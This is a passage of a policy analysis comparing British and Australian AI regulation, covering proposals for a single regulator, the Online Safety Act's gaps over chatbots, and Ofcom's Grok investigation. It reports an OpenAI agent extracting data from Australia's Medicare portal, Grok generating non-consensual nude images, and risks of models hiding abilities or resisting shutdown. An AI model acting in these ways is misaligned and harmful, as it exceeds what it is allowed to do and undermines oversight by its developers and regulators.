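Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had already proposed a more modest body in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. Holmes (2026) argued that a group of regulators with no experience of AI can "look like no competent regulator at all". His AI Authority would co-ordinate the existing regulators, identify gaps between them and monitor risks that affect the whole system. The bill would also strengthen rules on transparency, labelling, auditing and the use of copyright works.

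This authority would be added to the current arrangement and leave most enforcement where it is, so it is closer to a divided model than to the Joint Committee's regulator. It would have addressed Onwurah's questions, since it would at least have had the job of looking for gaps. However, Holmes's bill is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law without government support. His party is also divided, with Lord Harper opposing a single AI regulator.

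When Holmes launched his case for the bill in February, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, warned that waiting to see what happens turns into "whack-a-mole". Holmes also cited the institute's finding that 89% of the public support an independent regulator. That finding doesn't settle whether ministers should create a new one, because Ofcom is an independent regulator too.

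The government has objected to a narrower version of the idea, a single AI regulator for legal services. Asked about it in June, Lloyd said that it "would risk duplicating existing regulatory functions" and create uncertainty, according to Parallel Parliament. Duplication is a reasonable worry where a regulator already knows the field, but much less so for testing frontier models, because no regulator currently does that.

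### Australia's AI safety regulator

Australia's plan is narrower than either British proposal, and it has government backing. It grew out of the June incident in which an OpenAI agent took information from the Medicare statistics portal. The information has since become public, so the direct damage was probably small. But ABC News described the incident as the first breach of its kind involving this technology, and the government learned of it only three months later.

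Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken too long. OpenAI apologised for the breach and said it "should have handled our response better". A government inquiry then recommended, among other things, that ministers consider reforming the criminal law. Albanese accepted all its recommendations and announced the regulator on 10 November.

The regulator would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment, and identify and manage serious risks. They would also have to tell the government quickly about incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The EU's AI Act already puts duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, though Albanese called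 Australia "the first mover in this space", according to ABC News.

None of these standards covers material that users see, which is probably the main reason for not giving the work to eSafety. The office has some experience with the subject, because the Commissioner has asked AI companion companies how they train and test their models, but checking whether a developer can keep an agent under control is very different from asking a chatbot company about its safeguards. The plan also did not reduce eSafety's role, since Parliament passed the duty of care law 15 days after the announcement.

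Such a regulator's reporting rule would have been the most relevant in June, because it would have given OpenAI a legal reason not to wait three months to report the breach. However, the rule could only have applied after the company noticed the breach. Security controls might have stopped the agent earlier, but a regulator would have had to know what to look for, and no government had dealt with a case like this before.

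The plan also has a gap, because the standards apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, and an agent can reach an Australian website without being on sale there. A foreign developer with no Australian customers could cause the same kind of breach and have little to fear from the regulator. The criminal law reforms may cover such cases, although criminal law would be hard to enforce against a company overseas.

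The government has not yet set out the penalties, and the regulator's legal form will matter at least as much. The eSafety Commissioner holds an independent office but depends on ACMA for staff. A new regulator could have its own statute and workforce, or it could sit inside a department whose minister is also trying to attract AI companies to Australia. It might enforce the same standards quite differently under each arrangement.

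### Can the law define AI?

A regulator needs a clear remit, and critics doubt that "AI" is specific enough to define one. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "AI is not one thing", since it ranges from facial recognition to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. The committee's report also counts spam filters as AI. It quotes a House of Commons Library description of AI as technologies that perform "cognitive functions typically associated with humans", which could cover a chess program from the 1980s. If companies put AI into most of their software, a regulator with that remit would gradually come to regulate almost everything.

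Narayan's comparison with older statistical methods strengthens the objection. Suppose one bank unfairly turns down loan applicants because of a simple formula, and another does so because of a neural network. Both groups of applicants have suffered the same wrong, so it would be strange to send them to different regulators because the banks used different methods.

In 2016, Scherer proposed letting the agency define AI and revise the definition as the technology changed, so that legislators would not have to get it right the first time. This works, but it lets the regulator decide how far its own powers reach, which a parliament may not like.

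The Joint Committee favoured duties that rise with risk. Under this approach, the law can define AI broadly without doing much damage, because a spam filter would be covered but have almost no duties. Deciding what counts as high risk is still difficult, but it is a better question to argue about because it concerns harm to people rather than the kind of software they encountered. Rijo reported that the committee wanted to put broad principles in the statute and leave the detail to codes, which are quicker to change.

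Australia avoids most of the problem by covering only frontier AI. The loan example doesn't apply here, since a simple formula could not have broken into the Medicare portal. But according to ABC News, the government's documents use the term only for the most advanced models of the day, and those change every few months. A model could drop out of the definition because a better one had appeared, and still be just as able to break into a website. The law would also need a fixed measure, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

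Existing regulators have similar trouble with the boundaries of their remits. The Online Safety Act lists types of service instead of defining AI, so Ofcom could investigate Grok on X but not the standalone version of the same chatbot.

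## The case for dividing the work

Supporters of a divided model accept the strongest parts of both arguments. They would give a central AI body the work that no existing regulator can do, such as checking models before release, and leave Ofcom and eSafety to regulate chatbots that harm their users.

Two of the regulators who gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 came close to this position. Breeze wanted any co-ordinating body to leave Ofcom the issues it knows well. Stephenson, whose EHRC has had almost the same budget since 2012, wanted the government to fund existing regulators first and to pay for them to work together. Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a co-ordinating body over a single regulator, which goes further than they did in their evidence. Breeze described what Ofcom would want if Parliament created such a body, but he did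 not ask for one.

### Two ways to divide

One way to divide the work is for a central regulator to oversee models and the companies that develop them, while the online safety regulator oversees the consumer services that run on those models.

Britain's previous government outlined this split in February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The paper left existing regulators to make rules for the use of AI, and made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These models fit badly into a system that judges AI by its context, because a model with thousands of uses has no single context and no clearly responsible regulator. The government did not put the requirements into law, saying it would do so when it was confident that this was right.

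The European Union has gone further. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's counterpart to the Online Safety Act, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026). The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models the same month. OpenAI is now regulated under one law for ChatGPT and another for the models behind it. However, the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also supervises the largest online services, so the EU has divided the laws more than the regulators. National authorities also have duties under both laws, and governments have assigned those duties differently.

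The other way to divide the work is to give the central body only co-ordination and technical support, and leave enforcement with existing regulators. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) calls this kind of AI institution a "coordinator". It gives its members a fairly neutral place to agree on shared work and can act as their back office. In Britain it might run one set of tests for bias that a dozen regulators could use. Lord Holmes's AI Authority would be roughly this kind of body.

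A co-ordinator can also have some power over its members. *An Ethical AI Future* (Muirhead, 2023) proposed a National AI Centre to a parliamentary group on data analytics that Holmes co-chaired. The centre would bring regulators together, fill gaps between them and resolve overlaps. If it had reason to suspect harm from a new AI system, it could demand information or require another regulator to investigate. If serious harm was already happening, it could ask the Secretary of State for an immediate injunction. Existing regulators would still do most of the enforcement, but they could no longer decide among themselves not to pursue a case.

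### Britain's version since 2023

Britain chose the weaker kind of co-ordination in its white paper of March 2023. In the announcement, *UK unveils world-leading approach to innovation in first artificial intelligence white paper*, the government promised to empower existing regulators instead of creating a single new one. It also complained that a patchwork of legal regimes was confusing businesses, yet its plan left that patchwork in place.

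Five common principles were supposed to hold the system together: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision and get it put right. Each regulator would interpret them for its own field. For example, fairness might mean equal error rates to the EHRC and fair treatment of borrowers to a financial regulator. The principles are not binding, as IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, pointed out.

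The white paper also proposed a central government function to monitor risks, help regulators co-ordinate and address the gaps between them. By February 2024 the government had begun recruiting a team for it and planned a steering committee with the regulators, according to DSIT. The government also announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the approach, which is unsurprising because it placed no new legal duties on them.

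Ministers then asked 13 regulators, listed in LexBlog's *Background*, to explain how they were dealing with AI. The regulators included the Bank of England, Ofcom, the medicines regulator and the bodies responsible for nuclear safety, schools and legal services. The government published the replies on 1 May 2024.

The central function was meant to find what these 13 had missed, but two years later Narayan had still not seen a gap analysis covering the whole economy. The change of government in July 2024 may partly explain this. But the function had no basis in statute, so a new government could let the work lapse without asking Parliament. Supporters of a divided model can fairly argue that Britain has tried only a very weak form of it.

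In January 2026, ministers asked 19 regulators for plans to support safe AI innovation, and DSIT's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation?* adds that the regulators must report on their progress every year. In the 2024 letters, regulators had been asked about their general approach to AI, so the emphasis had moved towards helping businesses adopt it. The Regulatory Innovation Office, launched by the government in 2024, pays for regulators to experiment with new methods, according to Parallel Parliament. These efforts may make regulators quicker and better informed, but they do not make anyone responsible for deciding who should handle a difficult case.

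The government has since given AI more senior representation. In July 2026 Narayan took a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department and now attends Cabinet, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. This should help him coordinate government departments, but it gives him no control over how Ofcom or the ICO run their cases.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

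The best-established part of Britain's system, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), is older than the white paper. It began in July 2020 as a voluntary forum, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services. Its members are Ofcom, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the FCA, which was an observer until it became a full member in April 2021.

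The DRCF has no enforcement powers of its own. It cannot investigate a company, demand documents or make one of its members take a case, so it depends on members choosing to use their own powers. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the DRCF works mainly by pooling knowledge, explaining the rules to companies and bringing people together.

The DRCF's most practical product for companies has been the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot service that let them send questions crossing several remits to one place and get an answer from the regulators concerned. The DRCF has also gathered evidence from industry on AI agents and worked with the EHRC on a project about fairness in AI. Its latest workplan, DRCF (2026), adds research into what consumers think about AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a Research Lab to co-ordinate the members' research.

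Ofcom and the ICO, which share an office, have worked directly with each other on enforcement involving age checks and Grok. This suggests that regulators can co-operate on a case without a central body, at least when they already know each other well.

When Sobel asked whether the DRCF's membership had gaps, Breeze said it was ready to add members if it found one, but that four was "about right" for now, partly because a larger group is harder to co-ordinate. Stix noted the same trade-off, since a co-ordinator with more members may take longer to agree before it can act. But four is a small share of the 19 regulators ministers wrote to in January. The medicines regulator, the EHRC and AISI are outside the DRCF, although AISI and the forum talk regularly.

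Australia has a similar group, the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, whose members are eSafety, ACMA and the competition and privacy regulators. On 17 June 2026 they signed a memorandum formalising how the forum works, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital platform regulators forum's adopted memorandum of understanding* (2026). The next day, OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare statistics portal. The memorandum could hardly have helped, because the forum deals with digital platforms and none of its members was responsible for overseeing frontier developers.

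### A companion chatbot that gives therapy

To see how the two arrangements would work, suppose a small British company sells a companion chatbot that also gives therapy, and advertises help with depression. The company licenses a frontier model from a large developer, writes instructions that give the chatbot a personality, and adds its own filters. A 15-year-old boy tells the chatbot that he has been hurting himself, and it encourages the self-harm. Suppose too that the regulations planned for 2027 are in force and that Ofcom's remit covers the app.

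Three regulators have an interest before anyone examines the model. Ofcom regulates self-harm content that reaches a child. The medicines regulator has published guidance on software and AI as a medical device, as IAPP noted, and its interest would probably depend on whether the company presents the chatbot as a treatment. The ICO regulates how the company uses records of what the boy said, and is gaining powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act to require technical reports and compel witnesses.

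The table sets out what would happen under each way of dividing the work.

| | Split by layer | Central body only co-ordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates the app? | Ofcom, the medicines regulator and the ICO | The same three, with the central body's engineers helping |
| Who investigates the model? | The AI regulator | Nobody with legal powers over the developer as such |
| Who holds the evidence? | Ofcom has the chats and the app's instructions, and the AI regulator has the developer's test results | Ofcom has the chats and instructions, and the developer keeps its test results unless it volunteers them |
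| Who can order a change to the app? | Ofcom, or the medicines regulator if the app is a medical device | The same |
| Who can order a change to the model? | The AI regulator | Nobody |

The AI regulator might find that the developer's own tests had shown the model encouraging self-harm in long conversations. Ordering the developer to fix the model would then protect users of every app built on it. But a crude fix could make the model refuse to discuss suicide at all, which would make it useless to a crisis charity, so the AI regulator would need advice from Ofcom and the medicines regulator before giving the order.

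If the central body only co-ordinates, Ofcom can still make the company add filters or stop offering the service to children. That may be enough for this boy, but other apps would keep using the faulty model until a regulator reached them. The central body's engineers could test the model as any customer could and warn other regulators. They would depend on the developer's goodwill to see its internal tests, as AISI does now, and a developer that expects a lawsuit might not co-operate. Muirhead's stronger version would help because her National AI Centre could demand the information.

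Neither arrangement settles who should judge the therapy. Splitting the work by layer separates the model from the app, but a single app can offer both companionship and therapy. Ofcom would look at whether the company protects children from harmful content, and the medicines regulator at whether the treatment is safe and works. An app could satisfy one regulator but not the other. A country that splits the work by layer therefore still needs a way to co-ordinate the app's regulators, and the DRCF is not well placed to do this while the medicines regulator is not a member.

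### What dividing the work costs

The boy's parents may find that everyone blames someone else. The app company can say that the model was faulty, and the developer can say that the app's instructions caused the problem. The app company may not even know which is true. Muirhead found that organisations struggled to test systems bought from others, and that councils avoided AI when they could not see how a company had designed and trained it. Regulators can pass the blame too, if Ofcom waits for the AI regulator's tests while the AI regulator waits for Ofcom's chat logs.

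A lead-agency rule deals with this by making one regulator run the case and answer for the result, while the others must help. Ofcom would be the obvious lead here because the harm was self-harm content reaching a child. If the app had given an adult bad advice about medication, the medicines regulator would make more sense. The choice can affect the outcome because regulators have different powers and look for different faults. It would be better for Parliament to set the lead for each type of harm in advance than for regulators to negotiate it while a dangerous app is still on sale.

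Without such a rule, companies can also try to choose their regulator. The maker of this app might call it a "wellbeing companion" to avoid the rules on medical devices. Elizabeth Denham, then the outgoing information commissioner, told MPs and peers that compulsory audits and legal routes for sharing information would stop technology companies "forum shopping or running one regulator against another", according to Computer Weekly.

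Double enforcement is the opposite problem, and the Grok case shows how easily it can arise. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that one of Ofcom's grounds for investigating X was whether it had properly considered people's privacy rights. The ICO also regulates privacy, and the two regulators were working together on the matter. In a joint investigation, a company would hand over its evidence once and the regulators would agree on who penalises what. A small company facing three regulators that do not coordinate could spend more on answering their questions than on fixing its product.

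Overlap between government agencies is common and can be useful. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi studied US federal agencies that Congress had given overlapping jobs. They argued that merging agencies would not solve the problems of overlap, and that better co-ordination would often bring substantial benefits. They examined tools such as duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies, and joint rule-making. In 2010, for example, the environment and road safety agencies issued joint rules on cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy, so carmakers did not have to meet two conflicting standards. Freeman and Rossi also thought co-ordination could keep the advantages of overlap, because agencies that share a field can compete with and check each other.

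Their work is a legal analysis of how the tools operate and does not measure how often agencies that use them get better results. It also concerns agencies under one president, who can press them to agree. British regulators are more independent of ministers, so Parliament would probably have to write more of the co-operation into law.

Part of the case against dividing the work comes from international governance. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of international bodies for trade, the environment and other fields, and found that separate institutions can duplicate work, compete for authority and even contradict each other. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to use HFCs as replacement gases, although HFCs warm the climate. It took almost three decades for an amendment to resolve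 the conflict.

A national government should be able to settle such a conflict much faster, because Parliament can change both regulators' duties in one Act. Cihon and colleagues' evidence is therefore a weaker argument against a divided model at home than against scattered treaties. Their concern about duplication is more applicable, because national regulators, like the fragmented organisations they describe, each have to hire machine learning experts, who are in short supply. A central body that lends out its engineers would reduce this duplication.

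Cihon and colleagues did not conclude that centralising is always better. When a single body handles many issues, its failure does more damage, whereas a divided system collapses only if all its parts fail together. They warned that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended, for the time being, watching whether existing institutions contradict each other, co-operate, and fill gaps without being told to. In Britain, the four members of the DRCF co-operate reasonably well, but the country does badly at filling gaps, since nobody has taken responsibility for models before release.

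The split by layer depends on sharing information, because the evidence about one harm ends up in two places. A voluntary forum can arrange meetings, but it cannot oblige a regulator to hand over a company's confidential documents, and the law may forbid the regulator from doing so. DP-REG, Australia's forum, says it plans to improve both its systems for sharing information and the "authorising environments" around them, which presumably means clearer permission to share.

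A legal duty to share would go further, but developers might stop volunteering unreleased models for AISI's tests if AISI had to give its findings to a body that could fine them. Parliament could limit the duty to cases of serious harm, or give the AI regulator the right to demand test results from developers so that it did not need AISI's.

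## Which AI harms online safety law can reach

Parliament designed Britain's Online Safety Act around what people post, search for and watch, so the providers of two equally dangerous chatbots can have very different duties. The Act is also a poor fit for some of the harms people fear most from AI, because they involve no content.

### When the Act covers a chatbot

By Ofcom's account, the Act covers a chatbot if at least one of these is true:

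- It lets people share content with other users.
- It searches more than one website or database to answer them.
- It can produce pornography.

A chatbot that meets none of these conditions is outside the Act. For a chatbot that can produce pornography but has no search or sharing features, the Act requires little beyond age checks.

Even when a chatbot meets a condition, the Act does not cover everything it produces. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the duties on illegal content and children's safety, in Part 3 of the Act, apply only to content that users share with each other or come across through search. If a chatbot makes a picture for one person without searching the internet, Part 3 does not apply to it. Part 5, on pornography, may require an age check, but that requirement does not depend on whether the person in the picture consented to being shown.

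This can lead to odd results. By January 2026 Ofcom had issued six fines under the Act, one of them to an AI nudification site (Ofcom, 2026). The site existed to undress people in photographs, but Ofcom fined it for lacking robust age checks.

The UK's Online Safety Act also covers some companion chatbots but not others. *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor, contrasts services where users can publish the characters they create with services like Replika, where a user talks privately to an AI partner. The Act covers the first kind because other people can meet the characters, so it could apply when users made chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died. A company could avoid most of its duties under the Act by removing the sharing feature, although a child might be at just as much risk in a private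 conversation.

Some cases are unclear even to lawyers. Many AI tools answer questions using another company's search engine, and Winston Taylor doubts whether their providers control the search enough for the tools to count as search services. On social networks, the duties concern content from users, so they may not apply to a chatbot account that the network runs itself. If Instagram's own AI character sent a child a harmful message, Meta might not have to remove it, even though it would have to remove the same message from a user.

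Intent is another difficulty, because companies have to judge whether content is illegal and many crimes depend on what the offender meant to do. In English law, for example, encouraging suicide is a crime only if the person intends to encourage it. The Act allows for a bot's content to amount to an offence, but Winston Taylor argues that this covers the conduct and not the state of mind. If nobody had the necessary intention, the content may not be illegal, and the company may have no duty to act on it.

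The chair of the Commons science committee told MPs that ministers and Ofcom had given her committee conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI.

### The Grok case

In late 2025, users of X found they could get Grok to edit photographs to remove people's clothes. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes realistic fake images of women and children spreading across X. Users could make the images through Grok's account on X, so the same service produced and distributed them.

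Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, X said it had taken steps to prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but continued the investigation, because X might already have broken the law.

Ofcom is investigating whether X assessed the risk that people in Britain would see illegal images, took proper steps to prevent this, and removed the images quickly once it knew about them. Companies must also update their risk assessments before making significant changes to a service. This duty is particularly relevant to AI, because adding an image generator to a social network is the kind of change it covers.

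Ofcom had also questioned xAI, which provides the standalone Grok service, but said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. Part 3 did not apply because the service could generate a picture for a user without any search and without any other user seeing it. A commentary from CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, remarked that understanding this takes more than a superficial knowledge of the Act.

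xAI was not free of the Act altogether. Ofcom was still demanding answers from it and considering whether to investigate its age checks for pornography. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology regulation, recorded the February decision as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, but that goes too far.

On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into both X and xAI, covering how the companies developed Grok as well as how they deployed it. Data protection law applies when a company uses personal data, whether or not anyone shares the result. It could therefore reach the standalone app and the model behind it, but online safety law could not. Data protection law applied only because the pictures showed real people.

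According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok on X over the following weeks, using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. eSafety's notices to companion apps had relied on what the companies told it, so Ofcom's tests seemed likely to be a stronger check on whether safeguards worked.

In its most recent update, in October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts that had not proved their age could still reach pornography on X. This happened only in particular conditions and had little to do with the Grok reports. X fixed the problem after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom dropped the children's safety part of its investigation, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

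Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. It promised another update before the end of 2026. In February, the UK government had said its criticism led to the removal of the image function. However, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that a Reuters investigation had found Grok still producing sexualised images, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

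The case shows that Ofcom can start quickly when a chatbot is part of a social network. It is harder to credit Ofcom with X's changes in January, because governments in several countries were also criticising the company. It is too early to tell whether the Act will hold X responsible for what its chatbot made.

### The new power

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised in February to close the loophole and make all chatbot providers follow the rules on illegal content, DW reported. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April. Its section 248 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, letting ministers change that Act through regulations.

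Ministers can do this to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or help with priority offences, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. Priority offences are the crimes the Act treats as most serious for online services, such as terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse. The part about helping with crimes could matter a great deal, because it means ministers do not have to wait for illegal content if someone is using a chatbot to plan a fraud.

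The definition of an AI service covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if this is a tiny part of what it does. Ministers can impose duties on providers, require them to report AI-generated child abuse material, and give Ofcom more powers. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* described the proposal as letting ministers amend any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content.

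Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, thought this was a poor substitute for a law. She told the Lords in March that taking a power and then holding another consultation was "kicking the problem down the road", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She also objected that Parliament would have no oversight of the regulations. Ministers must lay them before Parliament, but members can normally accept or reject regulations, not amend them.

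Kidron proposed making it a crime to deploy an unsafe chatbot. MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) reported that 31 organisations and individuals supported her, arguing that the government's approach missed harms that go beyond illegal content. The criticism is fair, since a chatbot can isolate a teenager from friends over several months without writing an illegal message. But "unsafe" would be hard to define well enough for a criminal trial, whereas Ofcom already has guidance on judging which content is illegal.

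DCMS opened a consultation on 8 December 2026, ahead of a 31 December deadline for ministers to report on their progress. It runs until 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to lay regulations later that year. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that ministers are asking how to close the gap, not whether to. They propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee.

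The consultation covers chatbots, generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists code generators among the services currently outside the rules. According to DCMS, providers would have to assess how likely their product is to generate illegal material and reduce that risk, or face the same fines as other companies under the Act.

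The government also wants targeted exemptions, which could be important because the wide definition would otherwise cover a bank's customer service bot and a museum's audio guide. It will be harder to decide whether to exempt general assistants that most people use safely. An exemption based on size would exclude small companion apps from the rules, and eSafety found some of the worst safeguards at companies like these.

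Parents worry about more than illegal content. Separate plans would ban sexual chatbot interactions with children and make under-18s take breaks, according to The News International. But the illegal content duties alone would not stop a chatbot from giving a 14-year-old advice on extreme dieting, if the advice was legal. Social networks and search services already have duties to protect children from material that promotes eating disorders, and ministers would have to extend those duties to chatbots to close this gap.

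### One request through four services

Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without consent or to ask for one. Someone in Britain who asks for a sexualised image of a real woman without her consent therefore commits an offence whichever service they use, provided that the image is revealing enough to meet the legal definition. The company's duties, however, depend on the service.

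| Service | Britain now | Britain under the proposals | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | X must assess the risk, take proportionate steps to stop users seeing the image, and remove it quickly | X keeps these duties, and the provider of Grok must reduce the risk of it making the image | eSafety can order X to remove the image, and X will have a duty of care |
| Standalone app | No duty to prevent the image, but age checks if the app can make pornography | The provider must assess and reduce the risk of the app making illegal images | Codes require age checks for explicit material, with a duty of care to follow |
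| Chatbot with live search | Search duties apply to what it finds online, not to an image it makes by itself | The provider must also reduce the risk of it making the image | As for a standalone app |
| Image generator | The same duties as X if users can share images with each other, otherwise as for a standalone app | The provider must assess and reduce the risk, whether or not users can share images | eSafety has used its codes against nudify services |

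The proposals would remove most of the legal differences between the British services, as ministers want, but one would remain. The Crime and Policing Act requires the removal of intimate images within 48 hours of a report and a block on uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The removal duty applies to user-to-user and search services, according to a UK government memorandum. An app that shows a picture to one person has nothing to take down, so protection depends entirely on the duty to prevent the picture.

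Prevention is also difficult because Grok had no way to check whether the woman had consented, and anyone can claim that she had. A provider would probably have to refuse all sexualised images of identifiable people, including the few that are legal. That seems reasonable for images, but much less so for text, where the same caution could stop a novelist or a rape victim from writing about sex.

The type of service matters less in Australia, where codes already apply to explicit material that an AI service generates, whether or not users share it. The new law's removal notices for "fake nude material" help only if somebody has posted the image, and age checks don't protect adults from adult users. To prevent such images from being made, eSafety would have to rely on its actions against nudify services and on the new duty of care.

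In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies, including social networks, that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. Better controls on X would limit the damage from every generator, including those Ofcom cannot yet regulate, because images made elsewhere often cause harm when they spread on social media.

### Harms with no illegal content

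An AI agent that enters a computer system without permission may never show anyone harmful material. But the consultation includes tools that act for a user, so providers of agents could still have duties. If a user had an agent trick a pensioner out of her savings, the agent would be helping with fraud, a priority offence. Ofcom could require the provider to assess that risk, block obvious attempts and keep records of what the agent did.

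The duty would be much harder to apply to an agent that broke into a system on its own initiative, which is closer to what alarmed ministers about the Medicare portal incident. Nobody would be using the agent to commit a crime in the ordinary sense, and it would again be unclear whose intention counts. The hacking offences in the Computer Misuse Act were also not priority offences when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. Ministers can add to the list of priority offences, as they did with self-harm. Even so, they can use the new power only to protect individuals in the UK, and the main victim of a break-in may be a government department or a company.

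Criminal law does not settle the matter either. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Crime and Policing Act makes companies liable for any crime a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, but an AI agent is not a senior manager.

When someone asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, the conversation may be harmful even if most of the words are legal. Security staff ask the same questions as criminals when they look for weaknesses in a hospital's software. An online safety duty could require a provider to refuse plainly criminal requests, watch for suspicious patterns and suspend accounts, and Ofcom could demand information about how well these measures worked. But Ofcom would regulate only how the service responds to users, not how good at hacking a company may make its models or who should test them before release.

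The duty would also miss anyone who downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on their own computer, since the power covers internet services. Parliament can regulate a model directly, though. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. This works because such a model has one obvious and indefensible purpose. A similar offence would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model that happens to be good at finding security flaws.

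A wide definition of AI services does not necessarily give an online safety regulator much power over the harms they cause. For example, software that writes summaries of job applicants over the internet could easily count as an AI service. If it marks down women, though, each summary may look ordinary, and the bias shows only when someone compares hundreds of them. Job discrimination is also mainly a matter for civil law. An illegal content duty could make the provider deal with criminal threats or hate speech in the summaries, but it could not require the company to test whether men and women with the same experience got the same score. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office are much better placed to ask for such tests.

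Loss of control, in which a developer can no longer stop or correct a model that acts against its wishes, is the harm online safety law is least able to reach. It could happen inside a company before the public had used the model, when there would be no service to regulate and no user to protect. The closest provision in the Act is the duty to update a risk assessment before a significant change. Ministers could perhaps apply a similar duty to AI services, so that a provider had to reassess its chatbot before switching it to a more powerful model.

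Such an assessment would be useful, but the company would do it itself and would not need Ofcom's permission to go ahead. It would look for illegal content and priority offences, while examiners of a frontier model also need to know whether the model hides its abilities, copies itself or resists being switched off. Requirements to secure the model, report dangerous behaviour during testing or halt a release would need a different law. Ministers who tried to impose these requirements with the new power would probably lose in court, because Parliament granted the power for narrower purposes.

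### What Australia's duty of care adds

Australia's planned law goes further than the British proposals in dealing with harm to users. In July 2026, Telecompaper's *Australian government outlines AI consumer safety priorities* reported that the communications department would lead work on a law requiring AI companies to practise safety by design, which means considering a product's dangers while making it rather than leaving users to discover them.

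The Digital Duty of Care Bill that followed covers seriously harmful material and conduct, with further protections for children, according to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee. The committee also examined how the bill treats design features that negatively affect behaviour. A British regulator limited to illegal content would struggle to act against a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking late into the night. eSafety has a better chance, particularly since the lower house added chatbots that encourage emotional dependence to the harms the bill covers.

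The bill could also help eSafety find out what AI services really do. It covers researchers' access to data and "sock puppet identities", which are false accounts that investigators use to see what a service shows people. Such testing could have resolved the conflict between eSafety's findings and Chai's account of how it helped users who mentioned self-harm.

Its exclusions may be as important as its duties. They cover public interest, religious, public health and harm reduction material. A chatbot that tells a drug user how to avoid an overdose would have some protection under the harm reduction exclusion. A company might still block the subject altogether, because that is cheaper than working out which answers the exclusion covers.

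The duty has roughly the same limit as British law because it concerns what a service does to its users. When a hiring tool rejects an applicant, its user is usually the employer, not the applicant. The owners of the Medicare portal were not using OpenAI's agent either. Extending the duty to everyone a system might affect would turn an online safety law into a general AI law, and eSafety would need to know about recruitment, computer security and much else.

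Australian ministers proposed separate standards for frontier developers instead of trying to extend online safety law to cover them. The planned AI regulator would enforce these standards.

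## Whether existing regulators have the staff, money and expertise

If ministers bring standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act in 2027, the work will go to a team at Ofcom that already wants more resources. At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Pre-appointment hearing for the Chair of Ofcom* (2026) in May, the MP Emily Darlington told Sir Ian Cheshire that about 450 of Ofcom's 1,800 staff work on online safety, and only 70 to 80 of those on compliance and enforcement. Cheshire thought a new team naturally needed people to write codes first, and expected the balance of staff to change as Ofcom learned how the regime worked.

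In October Cheshire, by then in the job, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Ofcom was about the right size but was asking for more resources for online safety, "particularly with the social media ban" that the government plans for under-16s. Andrew Breeze had sounded more relaxed in February, when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the pace of AI was Ofcom's biggest challenge but one "that we are resourced to meet". The government announced the ban in June, which may explain much of the difference.

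### Ofcom's workload

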